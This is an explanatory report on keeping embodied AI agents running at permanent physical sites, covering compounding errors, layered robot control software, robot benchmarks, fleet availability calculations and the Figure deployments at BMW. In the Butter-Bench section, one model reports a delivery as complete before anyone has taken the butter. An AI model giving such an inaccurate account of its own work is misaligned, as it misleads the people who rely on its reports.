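# Long-running embodied AI agents: what a permanent physical site requires and what can go wrong

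## What changes when an AI agent stays in a physical place

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine it directs, such as a wheeled base with arms, a drone or a two-legged humanoid. A persistent site is a real place, such as a hospital ward or a warehouse, where embodied agents operate continuously and nobody resets the surroundings between tasks. Researchers also use "embodied" for agents that move a virtual body through a simulated house. An operator can restore a simulated house, but not a real one, from a saved file when something goes wrong.

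A mobile robot with two arms might have the job of keeping an office kitchen in order for a month. It loads the dishwasher, wipes the counter, puts the milk back in the fridge and reports when the coffee runs low. The software that moves its arms is called a policy, a trained network or program that turns observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into robot movements. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps camera images and a worded instruction ("put the mug in the rack") directly to motions. In many designs, a slower planning program, often a language model, selects the next instruction.

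A robot that can carry out a thirty-step kitchen instruction once may still be far from able to work in that kitchen for a month. *Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats robots that complete a single task and robots that stay in service as different kinds of system. In the usual test, researchers lay out the objects, give the instruction, record whether the robot finished, and put everything back. Nobody resets the kitchen during a month of service. Supplies run out, people move things and change their minds about where the mugs go, sensors slip out of calibration, and the robot's mistakes are still there the next morning.

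As a hypothetical example, if the robot gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right, it finishes a thirty-step task about 97 percent of the time, which looks excellent in a test. At twenty such tasks a day, it performs 18,000 steps in a month and gets about 18 wrong. In a laboratory, each error would end a trial and a student would tidy up, but in the office a mug jammed in the dishwasher rack is still jammed when the next task starts. This estimate is also optimistic because it treats errors as random, when a robot that fails on a sticking drawer today will probably fail on it tomorrow.

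*Robots That Last* is a position paper and has not passed peer review. It accepts that resettable tests remain indispensable for quick comparisons, and that its case would be weaker if rankings from those tests predicted which robots need little rescue and stay available over long deployments. It predicts, but does not yet show, that the rankings will diverge from long-run results, and it proposes a scorecard of long-run measures.

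### Problems that long-running software agents share

The kitchen robot is best compared with a software-only agent that also runs for months, such as a coding assistant that keeps a project's conventions from week to week. Comparing it with a chatbot that starts afresh with every conversation would exaggerate the differences. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to such long-running systems, and much of what it describes would be familiar to a roboticist. An agent can favor a summary written months ago over fresh evidence because the summary is easier to retrieve. A stored credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. The agent can also reuse a procedure it learned from one success when the procedure no longer fits the situation.

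Software agents also have stale memory, meaning stored beliefs that were once true and no longer are. The problem is worse in the kitchen, mainly because checking takes more time and effort. A software agent can often query the live calendar in a fraction of a second. The robot has to drive to the cupboard and open it to find out that someone has moved the glasses, because people leave no record of moving them. Both kinds of agent also face drift, as online services change their interfaces and kitchens change in lighting, furniture and habits of use. Both suffer outages too, although the robot may be holding a full jug when one happens.

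Irreversible acts are another problem that software and physical agents share. An assistant that has sent a message or half completed a purchase cannot undo it by deleting its own record. Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in the whole life of an agent's stored state. Still, a software agent does much of its work on things that people can copy beforehand, such as a code repository, a document or a database, while the kitchen robot works on things that nobody can copy. Physical systems generally lack an exact and inexpensive reset, according to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). A spilled chemical or a contaminated sample may be very hard or impossible to put right.

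When a robot stays at a site, its planning has to weigh the chance of finishing the present task against the chance of ending up in a state it cannot recover from. He and colleagues write this as a condition on the entire deployment. With probability at least 1 − ε, the robot must stay inside V at every moment, where ε is a small tolerated risk and V is the set of safe and recoverable states. This is demanding because small risks accumulate. A robot with a 1 percent chance each day of leaving V stays inside it for thirty days with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent.

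Reloading the robot's software does not help much either. If a technician restores Monday's memory on Thursday, the program will work, but the robot's record of the kitchen will be three days out of date. A restored software agent can also have outdated information about the outside world, but its operators can often save and restore its workspace along with it, which is impossible with a kitchen. Being unable to restore the agent's surroundings is a new kind of problem, while irreversible actions are an old problem that has become more frequent and more expensive.

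### Problems that come with a body

Physics sets the robot's deadlines. A mug that slides off a 90-centimetre counter reaches the floor in a little over 0.4 seconds, and nobody can extend that time. A language model that takes two seconds to work out the right response is too late. *Physical AI* makes the same point about sensing, where a correct estimate may be unusable for control if it comes too late. Software agents also have deadlines, some of them very short, but people set most of those in a contract or a program and can extend them.

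Energy limits are only partly new to an AI agent. A software agent consumes electricity and may have a computing budget, but it does not carry its own power supply. A robot uses charge on each trip across the kitchen and needs enough left to return to its dock. If it takes one tray too many, it may run out of charge in the doorway and block the way while still carrying a tray of glasses. He et al. conclude that a persistent robot must judge whether an action is wise given its later obligations, as well as whether the action is possible.

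A robot's body wears with use, and this has no close counterpart in software. Gripper pads lose their grip, joints loosen and cameras shift in their mounts, so an unchanged policy controls a slightly different machine each week. The hand may start closing a few millimetres to the left of a mug's handle, and a technician who checks only for software changes will miss the cause. Servers age too, but their operators can move a program to another server and lose very little.

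That remedy is much harder to apply to the kitchen robot, because the network weights that make up its policy can be copied but its body cannot. An operator can run a hundred copies of a software agent, try a risky repair on one and keep the best result. When the kitchen robot tries to free the jammed rack, any second attempt has to start from the state the first one left behind. While the robot's arm is in the workshop, the kitchen has no robot unless the office has bought a spare.

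A robot in a shared kitchen affects bystanders, such as someone who comes in for coffee and has neither read the manual nor agreed to be around it. Software agents also affect people who haven't consented (an assistant that reads its owner's mail also reads what other people wrote), but a robot can hit, scald or trip them, and they can avoid it only by staying out of the kitchen. It also makes the privacy problem worse, since a robot that has to remember where things go may learn who leaves the dishes and at what hour. He et al. warn that persistent memory without expiry and deletion can become "surveillance-like behavior".

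### From museum guides to vision-language-action models

Robots worked among the public for long periods well before language models existed. Rhino and Minerva guided museum visitors in the 1990s, and Nourbakhsh, Willeke and colleagues ran four museum robots among untrained visitors over five years. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) lists later deployments in offices and care homes, including CoBot, an office robot deployed for years, and the STRANDS project, which put robots in both settings. Most of these teams ran their robots at intervals, for instance daily, so a long deployment did not usually mean continuous operation. Two of the service-robot teams attempted it, and their longest uninterrupted runs were 28 days for STRANDS and 13 days for a robot at the company Willow Garage. Kunze and colleagues deliberately left out factory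 and warehouse robots, which, they explain, last typically because engineers build surroundings that are fully known and largely under the system's control.

Every system in that survey could navigate and perceive, but in most domains learning and interaction with people played little or no part. Robots driven by language models are nearly the opposite. RT-2, a VLA from 2023, combined pretraining on images and text with recorded robot demonstrations, and it generalised better than earlier policies in its developers' experiments. Octo and OpenVLA, two other general-purpose policies, widened the range of tasks further. Researchers have mostly tested this generation on bounded tasks with a reset in between. A robot that spends a month in the kitchen needs both endurance and breadth, but most of the evidence about endurance comes from the older robots and most of the evidence about breadth comes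 from the newer ones.

### Deployment in late 2026

Most robots that already work among people do narrow jobs and are not humanoid. Sales of service robots for transport, hospitality and cleaning reached an estimated 199,000 in 2024. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (The Business Times, 2026). The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many of those did no productive work and went instead to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants.

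Shipments have since jumped. The market researcher IDC puts them at close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports IDC's finding that about 70 percent went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. Around 30 percent went into real-world work, up from about 16 percent in 2025. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) reports a similar split, with entertainment, research and data production above 60 percent, manufacturing at 13 percent and logistics at 5 percent.

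A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, instead classed more than 70 percent of shipments as industrial and commercial, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The figure is probably higher because "commercial" is a broad category. Counterpoint describes a busy Chinese market in robots rented out for performances, which would ordinarily count as commercial. The two firms with finer categories agree fairly well, so the better estimate is that roughly two thirds of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms and shows.

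Most robots that have been put to work do a single job. Sellers reports that Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO in Georgia. Agility also claims roughly 98 percent operational accuracy over about 25,000 totes at the manufacturer Schaeffler. If that figure is the share of totes handled correctly, about 500 were not, and a person presumably dealt with many of those. Figure AI's robots spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts before the company retired them. That is long enough to count as persistence, but the robots did one task in one controlled area, a setting much closer to the factories that Kunze and colleagues set aside than to an office kitchen.

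Figure has also reported that several machines sorted parcels continuously for about 200 hours with no operator stepping in, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (2026), in *IFR*. That is less than a third of the 720 hours in a thirty-day month. He et al. would call such a claim incomplete, however long the run, without logs of human rescues, causes of downtime and repeated failures. Running totals of totes and parts also do not show how much human help went into them.

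GXO also plans a much larger rollout. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported in *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* that GXO and the robot maker Apptronik, partners since 2024, will begin expanded trials of the Apollo humanoid in working warehouses in 2027. The trials cover picking, packing, sorting, and moving cases and totes, and the companies will assess each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If Apollo meets these targets, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027, with up to 1,000 robots deployed worldwide over four years.

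Supply may delay that timetable even if the trials go well. In *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?*, IDC (2026) does not expect American humanoid makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028, and says Apptronik and other builders still depend on China for motors, actuators and batteries. Tesla expects to start selling its Optimus humanoid to other companies around the end of 2027. Gartner predicts that through 2028 fewer than 20 companies will use humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains, most of them in tightly controlled settings.

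## How a slow language model directs a fast machine

A robot clearing a table can take ten seconds to choose the next mug without causing problems, but once its hand closes on the mug, it needs corrections many times a second. Many designs therefore divide the work among three programs.

| Program | Receives | Sends | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (a language model) | The request, camera images, reports from the robot | The next instruction | Every few seconds to every few minutes |
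| Policy (often a VLA) | The instruction, camera images, joint positions | A short run of arm and gripper movements | About once a second or faster |
| Controller | The movements, readings from joint and balance sensors | Commands to the motors | Tens to hundreds of times a second |

The planner doesn't have to be a large model. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (*Butter-Bench*, 2025) note that Figure uses one with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, which shortens the delay. They think a small planner is enough for now because the policy limits performance on jobs such as unloading a dishwasher.

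Policies usually produce movements in batches, since running the network takes time too. In PHILIA, a multi-robot system that the robot maker Astribot describes in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), a batch is 32 steps, or about one second of motion at, say, 30 steps a second. The robot carries out one batch while the network computes the next, so the robot has already moved by the time the new batch arrives, and the hand may jerk. To address this, Astribot simulates a random delay during training, treats the movements made during the delay as fixed, and trains the network only on the movements that follow. A filter on the robot then smooths the transitions between batches.

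On a wheeled robot, the controller keeps the arms and wheels on course. On a two-legged humanoid, it also keeps the robot upright, so it must keep running while the planner is still computing.

### When the language model controls the joints

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a language model takes over the lower jobs. It tested twelve models, including several from Anthropic, which published the work. Most tests ran in a physics simulator. The bodies were a four-legged Unitree Go2, a humanoid Unitree G1, a Franka Panda arm in a simulated kitchen, and simple rigs such as a pendulum.

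A model could control a body in up to four ways. It could choose each torque or hand movement itself (direct control) or write a Python program to control the body (programmatic control). It could also send high-level commands to a pretrained policy, or train a new policy by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error guided by a reward.

Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. A real robot would have fallen over before the first command arrived. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator between model calls when they tested the rigs and the legged robots, so the results show what a model could do if it were fast enough. They did not pause it for the arm, which is bolted in place and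 can't fall over between commands.

Even with the pauses, direct control mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced but could not make it stand up. No model got the humanoid up from the floor by any method they tried, including writing a program and training a policy. The best programs kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which is progress for a general-purpose model but far short of a working shift.

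When the models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Newer models reached the right object more often and sometimes grasped it, but failed later in the task.

The models could often see the scene well enough but lost track of where the hand or the robot was in relation to it, a problem that faster computing alone would not fix. Berman and colleagues gave the models a movable cursor that reported the name and distance of whatever lay under it in the gripper camera's image. On a ten-task subset, this raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview from 6 to 32 percent, while depth maps and labelled images made little difference. A compass reading helped in the same way when the models steered the Go2.

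The MIT researcher Phillip Isola thinks these limits are starting to ease. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes a future in which a language model in the cloud acts as "puppeteer" for any robot with an internet connection. Isola cites recent demonstrations and newer models such as Fable and Astra, neither of which Berman and colleagues tested. He still considers robots controlled this way far less capable than robots with dedicated software, and he lists delay and doubtful reliability among the remaining problems. The essay is commentary and reports no original measurements.

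### What supervision costs

The models did much better when a pretrained policy handled the movements. For the Go2, Berman and colleagues used a policy that moves the legs to match the forward, sideways or turning speed the model sends. The best model scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. Models could walk the robot to a visible target, but they consistently failed at tasks that required them to remember the layout or plan a long route.

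Some informal runs on a real Go2 had similar results. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. One model judged a trash can to be out of the way, then walked the robot into it and dragged the can for a couple of metres. Another mistook the target's reflection in a glass door for the target and sent the robot towards the glass until someone stopped it. The kitchen robot would have to make trips like these every day.

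The arm's policy was a VLA called MolmoAct. It proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On the 40 standard tasks, every language model did far better supervising MolmoAct than it did alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor.

An edit helps only when the policy is about to fail and the language model can suggest a better movement. The loss occurs because MolmoAct is usually right on familiar tasks, and a supervisor that completes at most 5.5 percent of tasks by itself will mostly replace good movements with worse ones. Mythos Preview lost more than the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode the policy more often than the situation warranted.

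Berman and colleagues then created three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts. Earlier Claude models followed MolmoAct about as closely on these tasks as on the familiar ones, so their agreement was little indication of whether a proposed movement was good. The gain on new tasks is promising, but 36 attempts per model are too few for a firm estimate of its size.

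The size of the loss on familiar tasks is also unclear. Berman and colleagues write in their summary that the best supervisors close most of the gap, but in their detailed results they describe every model as substantially worse than the policy alone. Either way, a planner in the office kitchen should probably leave individual movements to the policy on jobs it has done before, and step in when the policy fails or the job is new.

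### Writing the program in advance

A language model can also get around its slowness by writing a program that runs at the machine's speed. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the same steps alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the commands.

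Both human teams had completed four of these steps, including connecting to the robot's sensors. Those four steps took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials.

It still could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with too little control to bring it all the way back. To control the ball, the robot has to detect when it drifts, relate the drift to the last push and adjust the next one. People could do this with a hand controller after some practice. The human teams had also failed to write a program for it, but a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded, so the hardware is capable of the task.

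The speed-up would be valuable to anyone installing a robot at a site, but we learn much less from it about running the robot afterwards. The three trials were short, a person approved each command, and none tested whether the resulting program still works after a month, when furniture has been moved and joints have worn.

### The planner's own mistakes

Butter-Bench tests the planner without requiring speed or dexterity. Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot that had no arms but had its own software for mapping, navigation and docking. The language model chose among simple commands, such as driving to a point, taking a photo, sending a message and returning to the dock. It had to deliver butter in an office, and the researchers tested this as five separate tasks and one full delivery.

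The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37 percent and GPT-5 completed 30 percent. Three people who operated the robot through the same commands averaged 95 percent. Each model had only five attempts per task, so their ranking is unreliable, but their gap from the human score is too large to be due to chance.

Many of the failures were social. In one task, the recipient had moved away from the desk marked on the map, and no model detected the absence in any attempt. In another, the robot had to wait until someone took the butter, but Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then left for the dock six seconds later. Training for robots did not obviously help, since Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google tuned for physical reasoning, scored 27 percent.

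The robot also went down stairs. It stopped trying once the researchers told the model that the robot was on wheels, but later the model drove it up to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge. A planner has no built-in information about the body it controls, and nobody can list every physical limit in a prompt.

An incident early in the benchmark's development drew too much attention away from its scores. The charging dock malfunctioned with the battery at 19 percent, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded to repeated instructions to redock with pages of mock-dramatic text, including a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models; Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis. One episode with an old model is weak evidence about current systems, but the engineering fault behind it is ordinary.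 The model kept receiving the same instruction, more than twenty times, even though its first replies had sensibly recommended that a person check the dock.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest newer evidence comes from Drone-Bench, another Andon Labs benchmark, which Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes. Models must write software that flies a drone through an office, finds a particular person and follows them. Andon Labs split the task into five simulated parts and used programs its staff had written with coding agents as the baseline.

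Claude Fable 5 reached the baseline on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, but its average run reached it on only three. In general, the models' consistent performance trailed their best performance by about six months. On a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the baseline program did, but an error in its map sent the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Spatial skill has clearly improved since Butter-Bench, but Drone-Bench does not test whether a model waits for someone to take the butter. Its best-of-ten scores also overstate how well a machine would do at a permanent site, where it has to work every day, usually performs at its average level, and will sooner or later have its worst run.

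### PHILIA and the robot gateway

PHILIA, for example, gives the language model no motor control. People write or speak to a single assistant, which stores the conversation, their preferences and the current plans. The assistant has one lasting identity, and each robot is a body that it can direct by name. Astribot built PHILIA on OpenClaw, an existing software framework for AI assistants.

Each robot has a gateway, an interface that gives the assistant a short list of high-level abilities and hides the motor control. The list states each ability's inputs and results. Typical abilities are observing the scene, driving to a named place, running a manipulation policy and cancelling a task. The assistant can use a new policy as soon as it appears on the list. Astribot can also retrain an old policy on people's corrections without changing how the assistant calls it.

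Before sending a command, PHILIA checks whether the person may give it and whether it needs confirmation. It also checks that the robot is connected and in a suitable posture, with its position established on a loaded map. Each robot may carry out only one motion-changing action at a time. If someone asks for the milk while the arm is wiping the counter, a fixed policy determines whether PHILIA switches to the new action or refuses it.

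Stop commands apply to one robot, so the system has to work out which robot the speaker means. In one Astribot demonstration, a robot named Alice cleans a table while another named Bob lifts a garbage bag, and a stop meant for Alice should not affect Bob's grip on the bag. Astribot tested how well seven language models sort requests, using 483 sample sentences. The leading models picked the right ability for 89 to 94 percent of robot requests, and the right robot for 83 to 89 percent of requests that explicitly mentioned one. A small model that runs locally picked the right robot only 28 percent of the time. PHILIA sends explicit stop commands to the robot without any planning, but a shout of "no, not that one!" may not count as explicit.

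At the kitchen's twenty requests a day, a 92 percent hit rate would mean one or two wrong choices daily. The kitchen's actual rate could be higher or lower because Astribot mixed plain requests with indirect ones. Confirmation would catch some of the errors.

Beyond this test, the evidence for PHILIA is a set of use cases in which its robots sorted food into trays, used a stored breakfast preference and packed a backpack. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* reports no long trial with a count of failures or interventions. Each time the navigation software starts up, an operator still has to drive the robot to a marked point so that the robot can align its position with the saved map.

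*HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with more emphasis on feedback from the robot. Each ability in the system reports its progress, its confidence, the kind of failure and whether the robot can recover from it. Unlike a bare "failed", a specific report lets the planner choose a suitable response, such as searching another shelf after "object not found" or moving the base after "out of reach". The system also stores the current goal, the unfinished steps and earlier attempts, so it can resume a task after an interruption.

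The measured benefit is in navigation. In real apartments, the full system came within one metre of its first-choice goal in 97.7 percent of trials, compared with 92 percent for the earlier method it is modelled on. The difference was smaller in simulation, at 82.6 percent compared with 80.8 percent. For complete jobs such as folding laundry, Zhou and colleagues give demonstrations and leave a proper benchmark to future work.

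### One request, with and without the network

Suppose the kitchen robot runs on software like PHILIA's and someone types "clear the table". A small local model takes about 0.4 seconds to recognise this as a request for a robot. A larger model takes about 3.6 seconds to match the request to an ability and a robot. The software runs its checks, and the planner requests an image of the table from the gateway. The image shows four mugs and half a sandwich, and the planner asks whether anyone still wants the sandwich.

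The planner then sends the robot to "the table". The robot's navigation software looks up that name on its map, plans a route and steers around a chair. The planner receives no updates until the robot arrives. It then instructs the robot to put the blue mug in the rack. The policy turns the camera images and that instruction into batches of arm movements. The controller turns the movements into motor commands and corrects them when the mug is heavier than expected. The gateway reports success, and the planner requests a new image before it chooses the next mug.

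In Astribot's measurements, the median turn in which the assistant used a robot took 25 seconds. At one turn per mug, the four mugs take about 100 seconds. The slowest 1 percent of turns took nearly five minutes or more, but with 122 turns measured, that figure comes from only one or two of them.

Suppose the network fails just after the planner has sent the instruction for the second mug. In PHILIA's design, the map, the policy and the controller all run on the robot's side, so the arm can finish putting the mug in the rack. But the robot can't report its success or receive another instruction, so it stands at the table with two mugs left, perhaps in front of someone's chair. Typing "stop" has no effect because the command needs the same network, which is why the emergency button and the automatic protective stops have to work without the assistant.

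The outcome depends on where each part of the software runs. If the internet connection is all that has failed and the assistant's control software runs in the building, explicit stop commands can still get through, even though the cloud model can't plan. If the policy ran on a distant server, the arm would finish its last batch of movements in about a second and stop with the mug in the air. A wheeled robot can usually stay like that for a while, but a humanoid has to keep balancing, so its balance controller must be on board.

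PHILIA checks for a connection before it sends a command, so the check cannot help if the connection fails afterwards. The people who run the site have to decide beforehand what the robot should do after, say, thirty seconds without a signal. A reasonable start would be to put down whatever it is holding and back away from the table, both of which it can do without the planner.

When the network returns, the planner has a record of the instruction but not of the result. If it repeats the instruction, the robot will search the table for a mug that is already in the rack, or pick up one that somebody has just filled. A stored task history like HoloAgent-0's would mark the second mug as unresolved but would not show where it is. The robot has to look again to find out, and by then someone may have cleared the rest of the table by hand.

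## Power, wear and upkeep of a site that never closes

Data-centre staff maintain the electricity, cooling and hardware that a software agent needs, but an office with a kitchen robot has to provide its own equivalents, in rooms that people are using.

| What the site provides | Why the robot needs it |
|---|---|
| Charging docks | Its battery lasts only a few hours |
| Network coverage on every route | The planner can't reach a robot in a dead spot, such as a lift |
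| Computers in the building | Stop commands and simple planning should survive an internet failure |
| Doors and lifts it can operate | One closed fire door can cut it off from its dock |
| Repair space | Technicians have to support a heavy machine while they open it |
| Spare parts | A delivery often takes longer than the repair |
| Calibration targets | It needs fixed reference points to check its cameras and hands |
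| Cleaning | Grease and dust build up on lenses, grippers and covers |
| Staff on call | Some jams, falls and spills are beyond its abilities |

Manufacturers can design robots to make some of this upkeep easier. Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03* describes a humanoid that charges through coils in its feet when it steps onto a stand. It uploads its data wirelessly at the dock, and its fabric covers are washable and come off without tools. The site still needs floor space for the stand and someone to wash the covers.

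BMW's experience suggests that a site should start preparing early. When BMW tried out the older Figure 02 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, it had to involve the people responsible for IT, occupational safety, production processes and shop-floor logistics from the first tests, according to BMW Group. It chose the body shop because that area was already highly automated and its workers were used to new machines, which is true of few offices.

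### Breakdowns, repairs and fleet size

Engineers describe how often a machine breaks by its mean time between failures (MTBF), the total operating time divided by the number of failures in that time. Mean time to repair is the average time from a failure until the machine can work again. Some engineers count only the technician's working time, but a site loses the robot while it waits for a part as well, so the wait belongs in the sum. Together the two numbers give availability, the share of scheduled time in which the robot is able to work:

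A = MTBF / (MTBF + mean time to repair)

Suppose a humanoid robot has 30 joints, each with an illustrative mean time between failures of 20,000 hours, which is more than two years of continuous running. If the joints fail independently at a constant rate, their failure rates add up, and the robot would have one joint failure every 667 hours on average. If any joint failure stops the robot, it would stop about once a month when running continuously. Batteries, cameras and wiring would add more failures.

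Availability depends heavily on whether spare parts are in stock. If a technician has the part and finishes in four hours, availability is 667/671, or 99.4 percent. If the part takes three days to arrive, the robot is out of service for 76 hours and availability drops to about 90 percent, even though the robot fails no more often. An availability of 95 percent allows about 35 hours of downtime per failure.

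Charging takes up working time too. A robot that works four hours for each hour on the charger can work at most 80 percent of the time. If a warehouse has ten posts to staff day and night, and its robots have 95 percent availability, it needs:

10 / (0.8 × 0.95) = 13.2, so 14 robots

The four-to-one ratio is realistic for current hardware, judging by published figures. Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development* lists a battery capacity of 2.3 kilowatt-hours for Figure 03, a running time of five hours and a charging power of 2 kilowatts, which implies about 70 minutes for a full charge. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports a running time of about four hours. The answer is still 14 with the shorter running time, although charging usually slows as a battery fills.

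Fourteen robots can cover the ten posts on average, but not at all times. If breakdowns are independent, at least two of the 14 will be out of service about 15 percent of the time, leaving at most 12, which can fill only 9.6 posts. With 16 robots, too few would be working to fill all ten posts less than 1 percent of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because a power cut or a bad batch of parts can disable several robots at once.

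The robots would work 7,300 hours a month across the ten posts and have about 11 joint failures. They would need a repair roughly every three days, which is a good reason to keep a technician nearby. On average, two or three robots would be charging at any moment, but after a long power cut all 14 might need to charge at once, drawing 28 kilowatts. Charging is simpler in the office kitchen, where the one robot can charge at night.

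### Figure's 200-hour livestream

Figure AI livestreamed this kind of rotation in May 2026, during a 200-hour parcel-sorting run that it had planned to last only eight hours. The Figure 03 robot on duty found the barcode on each package and placed the package barcode-down on a conveyor belt. When its battery ran low, it walked to a charger and a charged robot took its place.

During the first day, one robot worked while two others waited on chargers, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. The fleet formula gives two robots for the single post, so Figure had one to spare. Reports differ on the total number of robots. heise online counts three, Jungco (2026) counts four in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, and the name tags in the various reports add up to five (Bob,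 Frank, Gary, Rose and Jim). The later arrivals may have been extra reserves or replacements for robots that needed repair.

heise online gives the final total as 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds. This fits the pace earlier in the run, when techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reported the count in its title. However, the conveyor was a closed loop inside Figure's own building that kept bringing back the same packages. The total therefore counts how often a robot handled a package, and the robots faced much less variety than a quarter of a million different parcels would have provided.

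Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures. He evidently did not count mistakes with individual packages, since heise online mentions packages that a robot dropped or placed badly. Infobae's *Robots humanoides trabajaron 24 horas, lo transmitieron en vivo* (2026) adds that some boxes fell to the floor and the robot could not recover them. The roboticist Ayanna Howard saw barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt, but techAU reported that every package left the station the right way round. Howard's account is more convincing on this point, because even a few observed errors disprove techAU's claim.

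Adcock said the software also resets a robot automatically if it gets stuck or its policy "goes out of distribution", meaning that the situation is too unlike the policy's training data (Glitchwire, 2026). He said viewers would "occasionally see this happen". Glitchwire and Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* both report the claim that a robot with a hardware or software problem could walk away for maintenance while another took over.

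Under that arrangement, a robot could develop a fault and leave without ending the run. A warehouse manager might reasonably accept this, since the packages keep moving. Anyone estimating the cost of upkeep needs to know how many robots left for maintenance and how long each repair took, because a technician has to work on every robot that leaves.

All the performance figures come from the company. Jungco points out that no one independent of the company audited the run, though a continuous public broadcast is still better evidence than an edited video. The run was also short for a test of wear. At the example's rate of one joint failure every 667 hours, a robot would have about a three in four chance of running for 200 hours without a joint failure.

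### Figure 02 at BMW

The earlier deployment at Spartanburg is more informative about wear because the robots worked in a real plant for months. It also shows why it helps to have the customer's account as well as the company's. In February 2025 Adcock wrote that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one robot was working in the plant at any given time, outside production hours.

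The project later moved onto the active production line. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation over 11 months. BMW Group confirms the hours but gives the period as ten months. Both say the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, or 25 weeks. Full shifts must therefore have covered only about half the deployment, which fits Figure's reference to six months of daily running. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says two robots took part. If they shared the work equally, each ran for about 625 hours, slightly less than the 667 hours in the joint example.

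The forearm failed more often than any other hardware. The parts that move the wrist in three directions have to fit into a small space, where heat is hard to remove. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, and some of the wiring had to move with the joint. A fault in the board or its wiring could disable the wrist even if its motors still worked.

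After months of repeated movement exposed a fault, the company removed both the board and the moving cables for Figure 03. Each wrist's motor controller now communicates directly with the main computer, which leaves fewer parts to fail and makes the heat easier to manage.

How much it improves reliability is unknown. Figure describes hardware failures at BMW as "minimal" but gives no count, so outsiders can't calculate the mean time between failures from its account. At the rate in the joint example, 1,250 hours would have produced about two failures. Even an exact count from one or two robots would leave a wide margin of error.

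Figure's goals for the work itself were more than 99 percent correct placement, no human interventions during a shift, and a cycle time of 84 seconds for each set of three parts. Assembly Magazine notes that the company also did not report whether the robots met these goals. The published totals average one set every 150 seconds, but this may include time spent waiting for the production line, so it doesn't show that the robots missed the 84-second goal.

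Figure 03 has since gone to Spartanburg for a different job, taking mixed parts out of large containers and arranging them in the order assembly workers will need them. BMW Group (2026) announced the project in June and quoted Adcock as saying wireless charging should raise availability. If the companies publish failures and repair times as well as operating hours, the project could provide the first useful comparison of the two forearm designs.

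### Faults that develop slowly

Researchers usually charge the battery, clean the cameras and calibrate the arm before a short trial, and the trial ends before these preparations wear off. At a permanent site, small losses build up until the robot starts missing objects or running out of power, often with no single event to explain the change.

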